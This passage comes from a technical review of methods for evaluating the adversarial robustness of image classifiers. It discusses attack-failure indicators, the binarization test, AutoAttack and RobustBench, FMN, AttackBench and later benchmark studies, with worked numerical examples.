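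The only later figures for the other four models are on the RobustBench leaderboard. (Scionis and colleagues also tested a Sehwag model, but it comes from a different paper and its developers trained it for a different norm.) For three of the four, the RobustBench figure is close to or above the 2022 APGD result. The Ding model's RobustBench figure is lower, at 41.44% compared with 47%. That gap is only slightly more than one standard error, though the additional attacks in AutoAttack may also have found adversarial examples that APGD missed.

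A tutorial on the RobustBench page shows how misleading a small sample can be. Croce and colleagues run a reduced version of AutoAttack on the Carmon model with 50 images and get 52% robust accuracy. The full, stronger version gives 59.53% in the official test. A stronger attack can't make a model more robust, so the 50 images must have been unusually easy to attack.

Agreement with RobustBench is weaker evidence than it looks, since those figures come from AutoAttack, which includes the attack that I6 flagged. If APGD gets stuck, the leaderboard figure may also be too high, unless one of the other three attacks finds the adversarial examples APGD misses. I still think the claim that all six evaluations were unreliable goes too far. I6 correctly flagged one broken attack, on the model where it fired ten times out of ten, and seems to have given a false alarm on the Rebuffi model. For the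 remaining four, nobody has shown that the published figure is wrong.

### A faulty attack, an inflated number and a worthless defense

The claims that an attack was faulty, that the reported robustness is too high, and that the defense is worthless each need their own evidence.

An indicator shows that an attack had a fault. The attack may nevertheless have found nearly all the adversarial examples there were, as seems to have happened with the Rebuffi model. Showing that a number is too high takes adversarial examples that the first attack missed. The repaired attacks supplied these for all seven defenses in the main experiment. (I3 is the exception, since it comes with such an example.)

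A robust accuracy of 0% means that a defense gives no protection against an attacker who has full access to the model and this particular budget. Calling the defense worthless is a stronger claim, because it might still help in other ways. The Stutz model, with its rejection step, made errors on 68.4% of the accepted images under the kind of attack it was trained on, somewhat worse than the 62.7% for comparable adversarial training. Under ℓ2 attacks, which neither model had seen in training, its error was 52.2%, compared with 98.4% for the adversarially trained model. A ranking by plain robust accuracy would put the Stutz model at the bottom and would not reflect what its developers were trying to achieve.

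### Planting an adversarial example

In *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022) proposed a different way to catch weak attacks. They compare a defense to a theorem and its evaluation to the proof. A critic can refute a proof by finding a mistake in it, without showing that the theorem is false, and should likewise be able to reject a robustness test without first breaking the defense.

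Their "binarization test" plants an adversarial example and checks whether the attack can find it. For each picture, it works like this:

1. Keep the defended network except for its last layer.
2. Create many slightly altered copies of the picture well inside the budget (usually 999), and one copy at its very edge.
3. Train a new last layer to put the original and the inner copies in one class and the edge copy in the other. If it can't separate them perfectly, skip the picture.
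4. Run the original attack on this new two-class model. The edge copy is an adversarial example within the budget, so a good attack should find it or another one.
5. Try random changes as well. If these succeed nearly as often, the test is too easy to reveal anything.

An attack passes if it succeeds on at least 95% of the pictures. Defenses with a detector need an extra test, in which the attack has to find an input that the detector rejects. Without this test, an attack that ignored the detector might pass.

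Eleven of thirteen published evaluations failed. Other researchers had already broken nine of those eleven defenses, but the other two breaks were new. The original attack on one of these two, a defense by Sarkar and colleagues, found the planted example only 4% of the time. Zimmermann and colleagues found in the code that part of the network kept changing during the attack. When they froze that part and raised the number of attack steps from 20 to 75, robust accuracy fell from 60.15% to at most 1%. The other defense, by Yang and colleagues, used a detector that the original attack had ignored. An attack that also targeted the detector reduced the defense's accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

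Zimmermann and colleagues call Pintor's indicators "passive" because they detect signs that something has gone wrong. If no sign appears, the tester has learned little about the attack's strength. The planted example tests whether the attack can succeed on a model very similar to the defended one. This test also works for attacks that don't use gradients, which most of the indicators can't assess.

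This criticism is fair, but their test also passed two flawed evaluations. In one case the test was too easy, with random changes succeeding more than 75% of the time. In the other, the developers had set the attack to move away from the model's own answer instead of the true label, so when the model was already wrong, the attack sometimes corrected it. The planted-example test can't detect this, because the new two-class model is never wrong to begin with. I3 probably would have detected it, since the attack starts from an error and ends on a correct answer.

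Four improved attacks also failed the test, even though they had broken the defenses they targeted. An attack that fails is therefore probably not the best one available, but its results may still be useful. The tester also has to tune the difficulty, because even a good attack will fail if the planted example is too hard to find. The test is designed for networks with an ordinary linear last layer, so anyone with a more unusual defense has to adapt it.

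The indicators take little computation and usually show the tester what to fix, whereas a failed binarization test shows only that the attack is weak. In the Sarkar case, someone still had to read the code to find out why. But passing a suitably hard binarization test is better evidence that an attack works than triggering none of the six indicators. Both methods flagged the original test of k-Winners Take All, which appears in both studies.

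Zimmermann and colleagues did not test any of the six models that I6 flagged. Planting adversarial examples in the five from RobustBench and running APGD on them would directly test whether I6 had detected a weak attack or raised a false alarm.

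## Does AutoAttack, the standard test, solve the problem?

Croce and Hein (2020) introduced AutoAttack in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. Like Pintor, they had seen people try to follow the 2019 guidelines and still get their evaluations wrong, but they responded with one fixed test that anyone could run without choosing a step size or a loss.

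### The four attacks

AutoAttack runs four attacks in order. Each one works only on the images that the earlier ones failed to turn into adversarial examples.

1. APGD with the cross-entropy loss takes 100 steps. The step size starts at twice the budget, and the attack checks its progress at set points, the first of them after 22 steps. If fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or the best loss has stalled, it halves the step size and resumes from the best point so far.
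2. APGD with a targeted version of the DLR loss aims at each of the nine likeliest wrong classes in turn.
3. FAB, the Fast Adaptive Boundary attack, looks for the smallest perturbation that causes an error. It treats the boundary between two classes as locally flat and moves toward it.
4. Square uses no gradients. It changes random square patches of the picture and keeps the changes that help, for up to 5,000 queries.

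The DLR loss protects the attack from models with extreme scores. In its basic form it is

DLR = −(z_y − max z_i) / (z₁ − z₃)

where z_y is the score of the true class, max z_i is the highest score of any other class, and z₁ and z₃ are the highest and third-highest scores overall. If the three top scores are 10, 6 and 2, and the true class has the 10, the loss is −4/8 = −0.5. If the model multiplies all its scores by 100, the loss is still −0.5. Cross-entropy would round to zero in that case and leave the attack without a gradient, as happened with defensive distillation.

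The four attacks fail on different models. This table gives the robust accuracy that Croce and Hein measured on CIFAR-10 for four defenses, three of them named after a developer.

| Model | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square | All four | Developers' figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% | 47.04% |
| Ding | 50.12% | 41.74% | 42.47% | 55.53% | 41.44% | 47.18% |
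| Chan | 2.06% | 0.53% | 58.13% | 71.43% | 0.26% | 15.5% |
| k-Winners Take All | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% | 52.4% |

FAB found nothing at all on k-Winners Take All, where Square did best, while Square was the weakest attack on the other three. On the Ding model, it mattered a great deal that the attack aimed at particular classes, since untargeted APGD with DLR left 50.26%. (I6 flagged this model in 2022, and it was probably right that plain APGD had missed something, but the rest of AutoAttack had already found it.)

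Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 models without random components and measured lower robustness than the developers had reported for all but one. For that model, the two figures differed by 0.03 points, and its developers had used an attack that needed far more computation. The drop was more than 10 points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight. This is good evidence for the milder version of Pintor's argument, since nearly all the reported figures were inflated and about a quarter were badly wrong. The sample leaves out developers who did not share their models or code, so the true share may be higher.

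### RobustBench and its warnings

Croce and colleagues built the RobustBench leaderboard around AutoAttack. They rerun it instead of relying on the developers' results, and they fix the budgets at 8/255 in ℓ∞ and 0.5 in ℓ2 for CIFAR-10. If someone finds a stronger attack on a listed model, they put the lower robust accuracy in a "best known" column. For the top model in the original paper, that lowered the figure from 66.58% to 66.56%.

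The leaderboard excludes models that have zero gradients, behave randomly, or solve an optimization problem each time they classify a picture. Croce and colleagues argue that such defenses mostly obstruct attacks without making the model much more robust, and that no standard test works reliably on them. These rules exclude JPEG compression and random input transformations, two of the three older defenses on which APGD did much worse than the repaired attacks.

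The third, k-Winners Take All, satisfies the rules, but it exposed a weakness in AutoAttack. Square reduced the defense's accuracy by more than 10 points after the three gradient-based attacks had finished. Gradient-based attacks should normally do better than Square, which doesn't use gradients, so the 2019 guidelines list this pattern as a warning sign. Croce and colleagues ran Square again with 30 random starts instead of one, and robust accuracy fell from 18.50% to 7.40%, close to the 9% that Pintor and her co-authors reached by averaging gradients.

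AutoAttack now warns users when Square lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 points, and RobustBench flags the model. AutoAttack also warns users whose models break the leaderboard's rules. When the RobustBench paper came out, k-Winners Take All was the only flagged entry. The Square warning and the flag both depend on Square succeeding, so neither appears if all four attacks fail on a defense.

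The case for AutoAttack is still strong. A tester can run it through RobustBench with two lines of code, and it can flag some of its own failures. Researchers can compare results across papers, and nobody can make a defense look good by choosing too few steps. Croce and Hein intended it as the minimum test for any new defense and never called it the ultimate attack. Croce and colleagues also invite adaptive attacks, partly because developers might otherwise tailor defenses to AutoAttack.

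Other researchers have tried to improve on AutoAttack's fixed set of four attacks. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022), for example, describes a program that assembles a combination of attacks from AutoAttack's components. But AutoAttack is still the standard test, and *VanillaBench* (2026) describes RobustBench as the most widely used standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness.

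### From testing defenses to testing attacks

AutoAttack measures a model's accuracy at one perturbation budget at a time. *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (Pintor, Brendel and colleagues, 2021) introduces the Fast Minimum-Norm (FMN) attack to measure the whole curve of accuracy against budget. FMN does this by finding the smallest successful perturbation for each image.

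FMN alternates between changing the budget and taking a gradient step within it. Before it has found an adversarial example, it estimates the distance to the boundary from the slope. Suppose the true class leads by 2 points and the slope implies that a perturbation of size 1 would reduce that lead by 50. The boundary should then be about 2/50 = 0.04 away, so FMN sets the budget to 0.04. If it finds an adversarial example at that size, it may try 0.038 next. If the picture no longer fools the model, FMN increases the budget slightly. These changes get smaller during the run, and the attack settles near the smallest perturbation it can find.

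Suppose the smallest perturbations for five images are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.05 and 0.08. With a budget of 0.015, only the attack on the first image succeeds, so robust accuracy is 80%. It is 40% at 0.031 and 20% at 0.06. A tester can get all three figures from one run.

FMN clearly beat the older minimum-norm attacks in ℓ1 but only roughly matched them in ℓ2 and ℓ∞. Its developers acknowledge that it has more trouble with robust models that may have obfuscated gradients. The robust accuracies it gave mostly agreed with existing evaluations, including for the Carmon model, which I6 later flagged.

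FMN can also fail badly when it is poorly configured. In *Improving Fast Minimum-Norm Attacks with Hyperparameter Optimization* (2023), Floris, Mura and colleagues, including Pintor, tried different losses, optimizers and step-size schedules on nine RobustBench models in ℓ∞. The best combination gave an average robust accuracy of 64%, the same as AutoAttack. With cross-entropy as the loss, the averages ranged from 83% to 96%. Pintor's own attack therefore illustrates her argument, because the wrong loss made the same models look much more robust.

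*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024), which Pintor also co-authored, extended this kind of comparison to 102 implementations of 20 attacks. Every attack gets 2,000 queries per image. A wrapper around the model counts the queries, stops the attack when they run out, and keeps the best adversarial example, so the last-point error can't affect the result. For attacks that need a fixed perturbation budget, the benchmark searches for the smallest budget at which they succeed.

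To score an attack, Cinà and colleagues take the smallest perturbation that any of the attacks found for each image. Together these form a reference curve, as if one ideal attack had produced them all. The score, which they call optimality, compares the areas under the two curves:

optimality = (ρε₀ − A) / (ρε₀ − A*)

Here ρ is the accuracy without an attack, ε₀ is the budget at which the reference curve reaches zero, and A and A* are the areas under the attack's curve and the reference curve. If ρ is 0.9 and ε₀ is 0.1, an attack that never succeeds has an area of 0.09. With A* = 0.03 and A = 0.045, the score is (0.09 − 0.045)/(0.09 − 0.03) = 75%.

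The same attack can score very differently from one library to another. In ℓ1 on CIFAR-10, APGD scored 90.9% in its original version and 26% in the ART library. ART starts the attack from five random points by default instead of one, so it used up its queries before it could try smaller budgets. This gap depends partly on the query limit, and someone who ran ART's version at one budget with no limit would probably not see it. The gap is harder to excuse in ℓ∞ on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, where the original APGD code scored 39.1% and the AdvLib library's version scored 97%. AdvLib apparently scored higher because it uses the DLR loss by default, while the original used cross-entropy.

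*Evaluating the Evaluators* concludes that a robustness certificate may be invalid if it relied on a faulty attack, which matters more now that the European AI Act sets robustness requirements for high-risk systems.

AttackBench also supports AutoAttack's design. Targeted APGD came first in ℓ∞ on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and no attack matched the reference everywhere, which is a reason to combine several. FMN didn't come first in any norm. However, AttackBench scores each attack only against the others in the pool, so if all of them miss the same adversarial examples, an attack can score close to 100% and still be far from the true minimum.

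### Which parts of AutoAttack matter

*Less is More?* (Melis, Scionis and colleagues, 2025), another study from Pintor's group, measures what each of AutoAttack's four parts contributes. It tests three ordinary robust models and k-Winners Take All on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. The table shows the share of images misclassified after each stage and the average number of queries per image, for one of the ordinary models and for k-Winners Take All in ℓ∞.

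| Attacks run so far | Ordinary model | Queries | k-Winners Take All | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APGD, cross-entropy | 28.6% | 196 | 64.3% | 142 |
| Plus targeted APGD | 32.2% | 1,440 | 75.6% | 629 |
| Plus FAB | 32.2% | 3,290 | 75.6% | 1,267 |
| Plus Square | 32.2% | 6,683 | 86.5% | 1,818 |

On one ordinary model, FAB and Square more than quadrupled the computation but found no additional adversarial examples. They found almost no additional ones on the other two ordinary models. On k-Winners Take All, whose gradients are obfuscated, Square raised the attack success rate from about 76% to 86%.

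Melis and colleagues recommend running only the two APGD attacks on standard robust models and saving the full set for when a tester suspects obfuscated gradients. That would save a lot of computation, but a tester who leaves out Square also loses the warning that depends on it. Pintor's indicators I1 and I2 could warn the tester instead, as I2 did for the k-Winners Take All defense, and would add little computation.

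### Adversarial Frontiers

In July 2026, Scionis and colleagues combined the minimum-norm approach with AttackBench's score and proposed a replacement for tests at a single budget. They used 30 robust models, 20 for CIFAR-10 and 10 for ImageNet, with 1,000 images for each. They built their attack ensembles on 17 models and used the other 13 to check that the ensembles also worked on models not used to build them.

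A simple algorithm chooses the attacks. It starts with none, compares every way of giving an attack more queries, and picks the one that raises the average optimality score most per added query. It repeats this until it reaches the query limit. Scionis and colleagues saved the resulting ensembles at 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries per image. Each larger ensemble extends the smaller one, so a tester can start with the smallest and continue the same run if the result is unclear. If a new defense already looks worse than an old one after 4,000 queries, the tester can stop there, because a longer search can't raise the new defense's accuracy.

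The next table compares the largest ensemble with AutoAttack on the 13 held-out models, at the standard budget for each norm.

| Norm | Ensemble's mean robust accuracy, compared with AutoAttack's | Models on which the ensemble was at least as strong |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | 1.5 points lower | 13 of 13 |
| ℓ1 | 0.6 points lower | 10 of 13 |
| ℓ∞ | 0.2 points higher | 5 of 13 |

AutoAttack was slightly stronger in ℓ∞ and used fewer queries there, at most about 6,700 per image on these models. Across all 30 models, the largest ensemble's ℓ∞ figure was never more than half a point below AutoAttack's.

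The ℓ2 results show that AutoAttack is less reliable when someone tests a model in a different norm from the one the model was trained for. Extra queries don't explain the difference, because even the smallest ensemble was at least as strong as AutoAttack on all 13 held-out models. Three ImageNet models trained to resist ℓ∞ attacks, with differences of 3.9 to 4.8 points, account for most of the average difference, and none of the 13 came from ℓ2 training. Four of the other 17 models did, and on those four the two methods differed by at most 0.1 points. RobustBench tests models in the norm they were trained for, so these results give little reason to doubt its ℓ2 figures.

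Scionis and colleagues also object to ranking models at a single budget. They ran AutoAttack at ten budgets and found that 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 models moved by at least five places in ℓ2, and all ten ImageNet models moved by at least two places in ℓ∞. Some of this movement is unsurprising, since a ranking at a tiny budget is almost a ranking by ordinary accuracy. In ℓ∞, they report only one pair of models that changed places at a budget above the standard one.

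Their alternative is a score based on the area under each model's whole curve. It avoids picking one budget but gives equal weight to every budget up to the point where no model in the comparison gets anything right. A user who cares only about very small changes might still prefer the accuracy at a single budget. The score also covers only one norm at a time, and the choice of norm can change a model's ranking a lot. The CIFAR-10 model that came first in ℓ∞ was in the bottom half in the other three norms.

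Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that their ensembles contain only gradient-based attacks. The ensembles can't fully replace AutoAttack because they lack a gradient-free attack like Square to test defenses with obfuscated gradients.

Data from Pintor's group now support AutoAttack's numbers for ordinary adversarially trained models in ℓ∞, which make up most of the leaderboard's CIFAR-10 entries, although she had earlier called AutoAttack-based tests of six leading defenses unreliable. The group's stronger objections concern models tested in norms they weren't trained for, rankings that depend on a single budget, and unusual defenses that AutoAttack can't break on its own.

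Wang, Luo and colleagues proposed a test that uses no attacks in *Beyond Attack-Based Accuracy* (November 2026). It computes one gradient per picture and checks whether the pixels that most affect the model's answer follow the picture's visible edges, as they tend to in robust models. Across 38 models, it ordered about 84% of model pairs the same way as attack-based tests, compared with 50% for guessing. It ranked 14 image classifiers in about 18 seconds, while AutoAttack took 5.4 hours on a single large one. Wang and colleagues offer it as a quick first screen before fuller testing, and they judged it against PGD and AutoAttack rankings.
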